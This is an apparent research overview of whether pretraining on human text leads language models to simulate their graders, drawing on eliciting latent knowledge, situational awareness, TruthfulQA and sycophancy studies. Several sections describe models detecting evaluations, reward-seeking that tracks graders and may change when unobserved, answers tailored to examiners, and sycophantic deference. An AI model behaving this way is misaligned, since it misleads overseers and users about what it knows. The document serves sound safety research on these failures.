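# Does pretraining on human text make language models simulate their human graders, even without situational awareness?

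## What is a human simulator, and what does situational awareness have to do with it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It runs on a neural network, a long series of calculations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the output improves by some measure. The measure is first how well the model predicts text that people wrote, and later how well people, or stand-ins for people, rate what it produces. Researchers in AI safety worry that a model trained this way may learn to give the answer a person would give, even when the model has information that supports a better one. They call such a model a human simulator. It could arise from the training on human text, or from situational awareness, which means the model has information about its own situation, above all that somebody is grading it.

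### The two stages of training

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the usual training procedure in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document (such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread) and has to predict what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Training reduces the average penalty over an enormous body of text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

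Developers train models to predict text mainly for the other abilities that good prediction brings with it. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, a model needs some grasp of how multiplication works, as Marks and colleagues point out. But the loss, −log p, measures how well the model predicts the document, not whether the document is true. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example: asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weak language model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model gives this answer because it has learned how texts about broken mirrors tend to continue, though it may well "know" that this is a superstition and would probably say so if you asked.

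In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies fit their preferences. Sometimes people supply the right answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and whatever supplies the right answers or the scores is called the grader. A grader can be a person, a model that imitates people's ratings, another AI, or a program that runs the model's code and checks the result.

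Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that human raters can judge only a limited amount, automated scoring covers a small part of what a model might do, and AI judges have their own biases. A grader scores what it can see, and the model may have information that the grader lacks.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

The term "human simulator" comes from a thought experiment about that gap. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. No person can operate all of it, so an AI does. The AI's main component is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgments,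 and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good.

Many of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search might select one that swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's version, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, so the footage looks fine and earns a good rating even though the diamond is gone.

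However, the predictor must have represented the trick somewhere in its computation, because it could hardly have predicted reliably that the camera would keep showing a diamond without taking the photograph into account. To get at this information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on easy cases, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious. They hope that a reporter trained to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly.

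Two different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies every point (x, y, z) in space, while a person thinks in coarser terms, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and reports which of the person's categories fits. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in what the human "should believe" and the human simulator as filling in what the human "would believe".

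| What happens | Conclusion of a person watching | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond off in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| A robber takes it, then clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | The diamond is gone and the picture is a trick | No | No |
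| A robber takes it and the photograph is perfect | The diamond is safe | No | Yes |

Let x be the footage and actions, h(x) the answer a person would give, and t(x) the answer that the predictor's own information supports. The labels come from people, so the training loss of a reporter f is the sum of the mismatches between f(x) and h(x) over the training cases. If people judged all those cases correctly and the predictor understood them too, then h(x) = t(x) throughout, and a reporter that computes h and a reporter that computes t both have zero loss. They give different answers only where h(x) ≠ t(x), as in the last row of the table. That row cannot appear in the training set with a correct label, because the photograph fools the person who writes the labels. Christiano and colleagues do not think it is obvious which reporter training would find, though mistaken labels would favour the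 simulator and the relative simplicity of the two could favour either one.

A human simulator reasons from the evidence a person has, in the way a person would, and makes the mistakes that person would make. The definition doesn't require it to want to please anyone or to be aware that somebody is checking.

Harris and colleagues apply the same distinction to current language models, which have no separate predictor and reporter. The SmartVault's predictor learned from camera footage, so its reporter might have to learn human reasoning from scratch. But a language model has already learned a lot about what people say before post-training begins.

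### Situational awareness and its three parts

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is an AI system, how developers train and test it, and which of these is happening now, and its use of that knowledge. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and colleagues describe it as a skill, which a model can have to varying degrees, of identifying which abstract knowledge applies to the model and its current context and using that knowledge to choose actions.

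*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition of situational awareness that separates three things that are easy to confuse.

The first is general knowledge about AI training, such as the fact that companies pretrain models, graders score them, and safety tests come before release. A model can learn this from papers, code and news stories, the same way it learns other facts.

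Situational awareness also includes the knowledge "I am such a system", which philosophers call self-locating. In an example from Berglund and colleagues, Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He now knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know a great deal about how developers grade language models without applying any of it to itself. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), thinks that pretraining supplies the general knowledge more clearly than the self-locating kind, since it is uncertain whether predicting other people's documents gives a model much reason to form a concept of itself. A fluent self-description doesn't settle whether a model has self-locating knowledge, because a model that states its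 name and maker may only have memorised the expected reply.

The last part is recognizing that a grader will score the current episode. There is more evidence on this now than there was in 2023. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) state in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use in six models. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models act on it. Outside evaluators already treat it as a practical problem. The same paper mentions one who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often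 remarked that it was in a test. A safety test also differs from a training episode, although Berglund and colleagues note that the two can look identical from the inside, in which case no model could tell them apart.

### Two explanations for the same answer

Suppose a model has gone through both stages and now gives its graders the answers they would have given themselves, including their mistakes. This can be called grader modelling, meaning that the model computes, explicitly or not, what a grader would approve and bases its output on the result. There are two explanations of how it learned to do this.

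The pretraining explanation starts from the text. To predict a forum discussion well, Marks and colleagues argue, a model has to simulate the people taking part, with their goals and habits of mind. So before any grader appears, the model already has machinery for working out what a person would say. Human graders then reward answers that people find right, the existing machinery produces such answers, and training has only to strengthen it. An early statement of the worry comes from researchers at OpenAI. Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans think and say, especially if they learn from human data as current models do. A developer who trains such a model naively on human supervision might get back an imitation of the supervisor, with the model's better knowledge left unused. No step in this argument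 requires the model to know that it is in training. A system with none of the three parts of situational awareness could go through the whole process. (Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour simulated characters account for.)

According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a situationally aware model can learn to model its grader and aim directly at the grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. They call this reward-seeking, and it is the awareness explanation. Carlsmith compares a reward-seeking model to an engineer who works for good performance reviews and cares about the widgets only so far as they affect the reviews. High scores alone are poor evidence of reward-seeking because, as Højmark and colleagues stress, a model can consistently earn high reward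 without representing reward or a grader.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church of the 1400s training a model that has worked out that the earth goes round the sun. When the Church's examiners ask, the model answers that the sun goes round the earth. Both explanations predict this answer, but for different reasons. On the pretraining explanation, the model says what a person would say, and a person of the time would say this. On the awareness explanation, the model has worked out that the examiners control its training and will mark down the correct answer.

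Both explanations could be true of the same model. Pretraining might teach a model to predict people, and situational awareness might give it a reason to predict one particular grader.

### What hangs on the difference

If human simulation comes from the text a model is trained on, pretraining is an obvious place to intervene. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does so, on the view that post-training assembles the assistant's character from fragments of many writers' personas and so inherits whatever values those fragments contain. The paper focuses more on values than on factual answers, but the same reasoning applies to both. By contrast, deleting every document about AI training from the corpus should not affect a simulator that never relied on those documents. The deletion would target the cause in a model that tailors its answers to its graders because it knows about them, but it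 may still fail, because Carlsmith warns that a sophisticated model can infer what its developers tried to leave out.

Another option is to add information about the evaluator to the feedback. Harris and colleagues attach to each training example a description of the evaluator behind it, including the evaluator's flaws, and then describe an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. They tested this on a small model that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct, with rewards that partly favoured agreeing with the user. The model's acceptance of wrong sums fell from 47.9% under ordinary training to 21.6%. The latter figure is an average over nine runs, and the method worked in six of them. This looks promising for a model that simulates whichever evaluator the prompt describes, but a model that knows who really scores it would have reason to ignore the description.

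The standard fix for a model that has learned the wrong target is to train it on broader data, including cases where the wrong target and the right one lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works on a reward-seeker, because such a model also predicts what the grader will want in the new cases. It therefore gets high reward there too, and training does not correct it.

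The two explanations also predict different behaviour when no grader is present. The answers of a simulator built from human text don't depend on whether a grader is present, so it should keep answering as a person would, mistakes included. A reward-seeker's behaviour is much harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues argue that once it believes nobody is grading, the approval it was tracking is undefined, and its behaviour is no longer tied to what its developers intended. If it sought approval only to protect some further aim, it has no reason to keep satisfying graders who no longer have power over it. A developer might therefore catch a reward-seeker by comparing its answers under apparent grading with its answers when it believes it is alone, but this comparison would not expose a human simulator that was wrong both times.

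## Why would predicting human text teach a model what a person would say?

Pretraining penalizes a base model by −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue a text in each possible way, whether what they write is true or false.

### The loss and its minimum

Take a single opening, c, and let q(x) be the share of documents beginning with c that continue with the token x. If the model gives x the probability p(x), its average penalty over those documents, the cross-entropy, is

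L(p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x).

Adding and subtracting the same term splits this in two:

L(p) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)].

Training cannot change the first sum, because it depends only on the documents. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p(x) = q(x) for every token. (Since log t is never larger than t − 1, Σ q log (p/q) is at most Σ q (p/q − 1), which is at most zero. The divergence is −Σ q log (p/q), so it is at least zero.) So the best possible predictor gives each token a probability equal to its real frequency.

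Suppose people start 100 forum threads asking whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a common myth, and the first reply is "yes" in 60 and "no" in 40.

| Probability the model gives to "yes" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 |

The model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 is the closest to medical opinion, but its loss is more than twice that of the model that matches the forum. The formula doesn't include the facts about knuckles, so they can change the loss only by changing what people write, for instance if news of a large study persuaded half of those posters to answer "no".

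Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for whole turns of a conversation in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. If the data are representative and training converges, the model's distribution approaches the distribution of what people write next. As they note, this is an idealized limit. Most openings longer than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so the model can't learn how often each continuation follows them. It has to generalize from similar openings, and the loss doesn't determine how. Automated processes also produced some of the corpus, and the most probable continuation of that text is what the program would have printed.

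### A mixture of authors

The people who write a corpus disagree with each other, and mostly nothing in the text labels who holds which view. A good predictor has to allow for this. Its prediction can take the form of an average over everyone who might have written the document:

P(next | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) × P(next | context, a).

The letter a stands for a possible author. P(a | context) is the probability that this author wrote the text so far, and P(next | context, a) is the probability that they would continue it in a given way.

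Suppose forum members repeat the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis in 60% of their answers, and doctors repeat it in 5% of theirs. If the context looks like a health thread, where the writer is a forum member with probability 0.7 and a doctor with probability 0.3, the model should give the myth a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5%. If the same question appears in what looks like a textbook, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, the myth's probability falls to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.75%. The model knows the same things about joints in both cases, and only its estimate of who is writing has changed.

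The weights also shift as a document goes on. If the thread's next sentence uses a technical term that doctors are nine times as likely as non-doctors to use, the odds that the writer is a doctor rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 0.79, and the probability of the myth falls to about 16%.

This formula is a law of probability, so it holds for any predictor at the minimum, and a network could in principle arrive at the same numbers without representing authors. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested whether networks do represent them, using a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles.

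The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but most of the network's articles were coherent. About 31% were consistent with an A-author and 33% with a B-author, while the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. These proportions are close to the true ones. A linear classifier reading the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author of a new article 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-articles, 89% of what it produced was A-type. So the network had formed an internal variable for the author without any label for it, and its output depended on that variable. The experiment shows that prediction can produce such a variable, though in a very easy case, with three kinds of author and beliefs that amount to lists.

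### Simulators and role play

Real authors write for reasons, so Andreas describes each author as having both beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. These lead to an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to the text. The language model is given only the text, but some text is hard to predict without considering the author's beliefs. For example, a document might begin "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anybody believes this, so frequency in the training data is little help. To continue the document plausibly, the model needs some idea of what else a person who believed that would believe.

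On this basis, Andreas claims that language models predicting text sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author or of a person the text mentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write. An experiment he ran with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye supports both claims for simple beliefs. They used language models on text adventures and laboratory instructions, and found that a linear classifier could read facts about the objects in a text from the models' activations with up to 97% accuracy, even where the text only implied them. After they edited the representation of a full beaker to "empty", the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas describes these findings as narrow slices useful for specific tasks, and lists many failures, for example with negation.

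*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, which lets people say that the character "believes" or "wants" something without implying that the underlying network does. Following the writer Janus, the paper calls the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The same network can produce both an astronomer and a flat-earther. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author who must keep track of what each character knows and wants.

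Shanahan and colleagues point out that the theatrical comparison has limits. An actor in a scripted play knows the part beforehand, whereas a language model starts with a distribution over characters and narrows it as the dialogue proceeds, more like a performer in improvised theatre. Each token it produces becomes part of the context and changes how likely each character is. If the model happens to write "I see this in my clinic every week", a doctor becomes much more likely, and the rest of the reply will probably deny the myth. Another run of the same prompt may produce a forum member instead.

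So "what would a person say?" has no definite answer until the context establishes which person is speaking, and a few facts about them aren't enough. Kang and colleagues note that a short list of traits fits a whole population, so a model can give the speaker incompatible life histories in two runs from the same list without making an error. The average may also describe nobody. In the knuckle example, no writer repeats the myth 43.5% of the time, because forum members repeat it far more often and doctors far less. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to use clues about a person to predict what that person would write, which is more flexible than imitating a typical person and could also work for a particular grader.

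### From writer to judge

The argument has a gap here, because graders mostly judge answers rather than write them, and what a person would write can be very different from what they would approve of. Someone who can't write a decent sonnet may still recognize one. People also write insults and lazy jokes that they would mark down if a company paid them to rate replies.

In symbols, a model of a writer gives P(reply | question) and a model of a judge gives P(approval | question, reply). Pretraining does teach the judge's probability too, wherever the corpus contains a judgment next to the thing judged. Product reviews come with descriptions of the product, marked exams with the student's answers, and forum posts with vote counts and replies such as "thanks, that fixed it". Predicting the word "thanks" is ordinary next-token prediction. The two probabilities then combine:

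P(reply | question, approval) ∝ P(reply | question) × P(approval | question, reply).

In the health thread, 43.5% of replies repeat the myth. If readers thank the writer for 80% of those replies and only 50% of the correct ones, perhaps because the myth matches what their parents told them, then the myth's share of the thanked replies is 0.348 / (0.348 + 0.2825), or about 55%. A base model that had learned both factors would repeat the myth more often when the context signalled a popular reply. On a site where the readers were physicians, the same signal would make the model repeat the myth less often.

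Writers also anticipate their readers. A student writes what the examiner wants to see, and a job applicant does the same for an employer. Andreas treats this as normal, since people communicate to get others to do something. So a model that predicts well what people write has to predict, to some extent, what they expect their readers to like.

There is some direct evidence that networks pick up judgments from text alone. Andreas describes how Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. On film reviews, that unit alone predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and holding it at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. The network had learned to represent approval without being trained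 to approve of anything, but the approval it represented was the writer's own. A reviewer states that verdict in nearly every sentence, which makes it much easier to learn than the verdict a silent grader would reach on a difficult answer.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a much stronger claim. They prove that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model. Their proof treats writing as a series of decisions, in which the text so far, s, is the situation and the next token, a, is the action. Inverse reinforcement learning then works backwards from the writers' choices to a reward that would make those choices good ones. The model's raw scores for the possible tokens play the part of Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after adding a to s. Subtracting the value of the longer text that results, s′, leaves the reward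 for that one token. In the simplest form,

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b),

where b runs over the tokens that could follow s′.

The mathematics requires the training data to be near-optimal demonstrations by experts, an assumption that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states explicitly. This may be roughly true of a collection of worked proofs, but it is false of the knuckle forum. There, 60% of the writers answer "yes", so a reward inferred from their choices favours "yes", even if every reader disapproves. The theorem converts what writers tend to do into a score, which matches a judge's score only to the extent that writers already write what the judge wants.

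Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give another reason for caution about scores like these. They compared two ways of getting a reward from the same language model, using the same data and training loss. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a reply, and the other adds a linear layer that reads the model's internal activations. Rewards based on word probabilities relied more on superficial features of the wording and often generalized worse, especially when the wording changed. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) also uses a linear readout of a model's activations, in this case to choose the best of several candidate answers, and the readout needs only a few training examples. The information needed to judge an answer seems easier to find in a model's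 activations than in its estimate of what somebody would write. But these readouts learned which answers count as good from labels or preferences, so they don't show that a base model uses any such judgment when it produces text.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show that the replies a judge scores highly can be very different from the replies people write. They trained a small language model to produce the next turn in everyday conversations written by people. In one condition, the judge was another language model, which scored each reply on how well it matched the meaning of the real reply and how much of the real reply's information it included. In the other condition, training directly raised the probability of the real reply.

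| Training | Mean log-probability of the real human reply (higher is better) | How often raters preferred the model's reply to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| On the judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| On the judge's score, with written reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
| On the real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| On the real replies, with reasoning rewarded only if it helps prediction | −1.24 | 49.75% |

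The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model got worse at predicting people. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies, full of affirmations that earned high scores but that people don't use in ordinary conversation. The judge was a language model with a narrow rubric, and a human judge might have done less damage. But the scores and the model's predictive accuracy diverged even though the judge compared each reply with what a person had actually said, which should have kept the two close together.

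Pretraining gives a model a lot of information about judges, though less directly than it does about writers. This information is also uneven, since the web is full of opinions on restaurants but has far fewer examples of paid raters comparing two answers to a technical question.

### Prediction can take more knowledge than writing

The main objection to this picture is that it understates how hard prediction can be. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A person can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them, but a model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8633. With large enough primes, the model's task becomes infeasible while the person's stays easy. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper, where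 the scientist copies down numbers from an experiment, but a model needs some information about how the experiment would turn out to predict them well.

Similarly, a model that predicts human errors isn't necessarily as error-prone as the people it predicts. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make and play them on stage. He also notes that people may spend hours on a text, while the model has a limited number of computational steps to predict each token. He infers that a network that could do this would be unlikely to think like a human.

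Readers of the essay replied that it draws conclusions about the trained model from facts about the training task. They argued that you can't tell what a real network with a mediocre score is doing inside just from knowing that its task is prediction and that no human could predict perfectly. One commenter observed that predicting text almost perfectly is very hard, but that we can infer little from this about how hard it is to predict text as well as a particular system does. Another complained that in the discussion Yudkowsky retreated to the weaker claim that being human is not enough to solve the task. That claim is true and is sufficient here. The loss continues to reward better prediction after a model has surpassed the ability of the people it predicts.

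This weakens the pretraining explanation less than the essay's title suggests, because the actress is a human simulator while she stays in the role. If language models could learn only what their writers knew, a human simulator would have little better information to leave out of its answers.

The objection changes the account of what pretraining builds. When a text reports an opinion, predicting it well means working out what the writer believed. When it reports a measurement, a football score or the output of a program, the writer's beliefs hardly matter, and predicting it well means working out what happened. A single corpus trains both abilities. In the SmartVault's notation, a model predicts its pretraining text better if it can compute both the person's answer, h(x), and the better-informed one, t(x). It may even need t(x) to compute h(x), for example to predict that a witness who stood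 behind a pillar will describe the accident wrongly.

Imitating a person well also takes skill, and present models don't fully have it. Kang and colleagues report that language models have difficulty "unknowing" things that a given person would not know. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. This counts against any claim that models simply mirror the people who wrote their training text, because some of the model's better knowledge shows up in its imitation.

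### Three meanings of "default computation"

The claim that "what would a person say here?" is a language model's default computation could mean several things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from confusing them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related complaint about the phrase "next-token predictor", which it calls a confusion of levels. Humans learn partly by predicting what they will sense next, but nobody takes that as a full description of human thought.

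One reading of the claim is that a base model, given a typical human document, continues it roughly as its writer would have. The argument from the loss establishes this in the ideal case, but how close real models come has to be measured. The argument applies only to contexts that resemble the training text, because the loss doesn't directly constrain how a model continues an opening that no one would have written.

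One claim is that the network contains reusable variables for who is speaking, what they believe and what they would approve of, and that later training can use them. Reaching the minimum loss wouldn't establish this, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and not on how the network computes them. An impossibly large lookup table with the same probabilities would have the same loss. The support comes from examining the internals of real networks, as with the toy encyclopedia and the unit that tracked sentiment. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in modern chatbots' activations that measures how far a model is in its usual assistant character. It finds the same direction in the pretrained versions, where the direction mainly promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Marks and colleagues report more generally that tools for decomposing a base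 model's activations into recognizable features usually still work after post-training. They caution that reused features may be the easiest ones for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Overall, the evidence for reusable representations of characters is good. There is less evidence that models represent what a human grader would conclude from limited evidence, which human simulation requires.

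**The easiest solution for later training to find** is the meaning that matters most for safety, and the argument doesn't establish it. Where h(x) and t(x) agree, as in the SmartVault's training cases, post-training will strengthen whichever computation it can connect to the output with the smallest change. The human answer has an advantage, since a base model already outputs something like it whenever a document calls for someone's opinion. But the textbook example shows that a base model can also get much closer to the truth with a change of context and no new knowledge. If post-training mainly shifts the weights towards careful, well-informed authors, the model could give an expert's answer where its graders would have given their own. It would still be simulating a person, and it would still be wrong wherever the experts are. To give its own best estimate on questions where no human author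 has the answer, the model would need a connection between that estimate and the output, which ordinary documents seldom exercise. The pretraining loss alone doesn't determine how hard that connection is to learn.

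## Do models trained only on text answer as people do?

If human simulation comes from pretraining, it should already appear in base models, which no grader has scored. They should repeat common human mistakes and be good at predicting what real people say. They might also side with whoever is asking, since people in conversation often do.

### Common falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They are meant to test for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely in the training text. Models also give false answers because they haven't learned the text well enough, as when GPT-3 answered that 1241 × 123 is 14,812 (it is 152,643). A bigger model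 matches the text more closely, so it should make fewer errors like that one but repeat more misconceptions.

The results fitted this prediction. Lin and colleagues tested three families of models trained only to predict text, and a fourth family tuned to answer questions. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access and about two minutes per question. Within a family, larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a version one-sixtieth its size. Only the largest GPT-3 repeated the superstition about broken mirrors, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

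The scoring helps small models because any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, including "No comment" and the remark about glass. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question, and they did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. The choice of questions is a bigger problem for the 58% figure. While writing the first 437, Lin and colleagues discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the score doesn't estimate how often a base model repeats falsehoods in general.

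The trend didn't last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update to the benchmark, judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to the human baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is chat-tuned, so its score doesn't show how its base model would have answered. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training changed accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by up to 17 points, but by only a few points on the other three sets of questions.

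TruthfulQA is still good evidence that the base models of 2021 repeated popular errors, but it is weak evidence about the base models of 2026. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A version released in response pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format. *Judging by the Cover* found that six surface features, such as whether an answer opens with a negation and how much it hedges, still help to tell the true answers from the false ones in that version, so a model could do well by recognizing the style of a debunking. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have seen the answers in training.

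### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to think. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with certain views, then asked a question on which opinions differ. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and later training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. If this held generally, we would need little more evidence for the pretraining explanation.

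The following year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy at any size. The original GPT-3 base model sided with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. Nostalgebraist also tried Perez and colleagues' scoring method and prompt ending, in case either explained the discrepancy, and the results barely changed. Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability, and the last words of their prompts differed slightly.

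The remaining possible explanation is a difference between the models, which came from different companies and learned from different text. Both tests presented a dialogue between a "Human" and an "Assistant", and a base model answers such a prompt by predicting whether the second speaker shares the first one's views. A model trained on many conversations between like-minded forum members would therefore be more likely to predict agreement than one trained on many arguments. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the two sets of models.

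Open models have since let researchers compare a base model with its own chat-tuned version. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave both versions identical multiple-choice prompts, with and without a cue towards a wrong answer, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and wrongly with it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched this way on 11 questions and the tuned version on about 5,950. In four of the five model families, the base model switched less than 5% as often as the tuned one.

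This is weaker evidence that post-training creates the behaviour than it first appeared, because a model can abandon a correct answer only if it gave one to begin with. Three months later, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) reported in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that four of six base models rarely answer correctly when the question comes in chat format. In plain text, base models often followed the cues. On questions that both the base and tuned versions could answer, tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six families. Tuning raised cue-following in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%, but that increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the generated text.

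Yao and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by separating how strongly a model held its answer from how far the user's claim moved it. The model's lead is

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the lead. The answer can change to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2. A base model with a lead of 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1 for its own answer, ends up with the same odds against it. A tuned model with a lead of 5 still favours its own answer by about 20 to 1. The user's opinion had the same influence on both models, but only the base model changed its answer. Post-training typically makes the lead much larger, so a tuned model can look more independent while giving the user's opinion as much weight as before.

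Yao and colleagues measured the push in five families of open models and found that every base model moved towards a claimed answer. It moved further for a professor than for a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons, the base and released versions agreed in direction in 196 of 200 cases. One would expect this of a model that has learned from text how often different sources are right. But much of the effect has nothing to do with trust, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of that sentence, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7.

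De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 base and tuned models in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. As a control, they told models that the user was a professor or a child without endorsing an answer, which changed fewer than 1% of the models' correct answers. Endorsing a wrong answer changed between 17% and 55%, depending on who endorsed it and how confidently. Larger base models favored the true answer by a wider margin but were also slightly easier to sway. Studies that count only changed answers could therefore find that sycophancy rises or falls with size, depending on how hard their questions are.

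Yao and colleagues also tested how models respond when a user objects to their answer. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could measure gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of certainty, except for the answers that one model held least firmly. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes models defer to a claim in the prompt, while post-training makes them give in to an objection.

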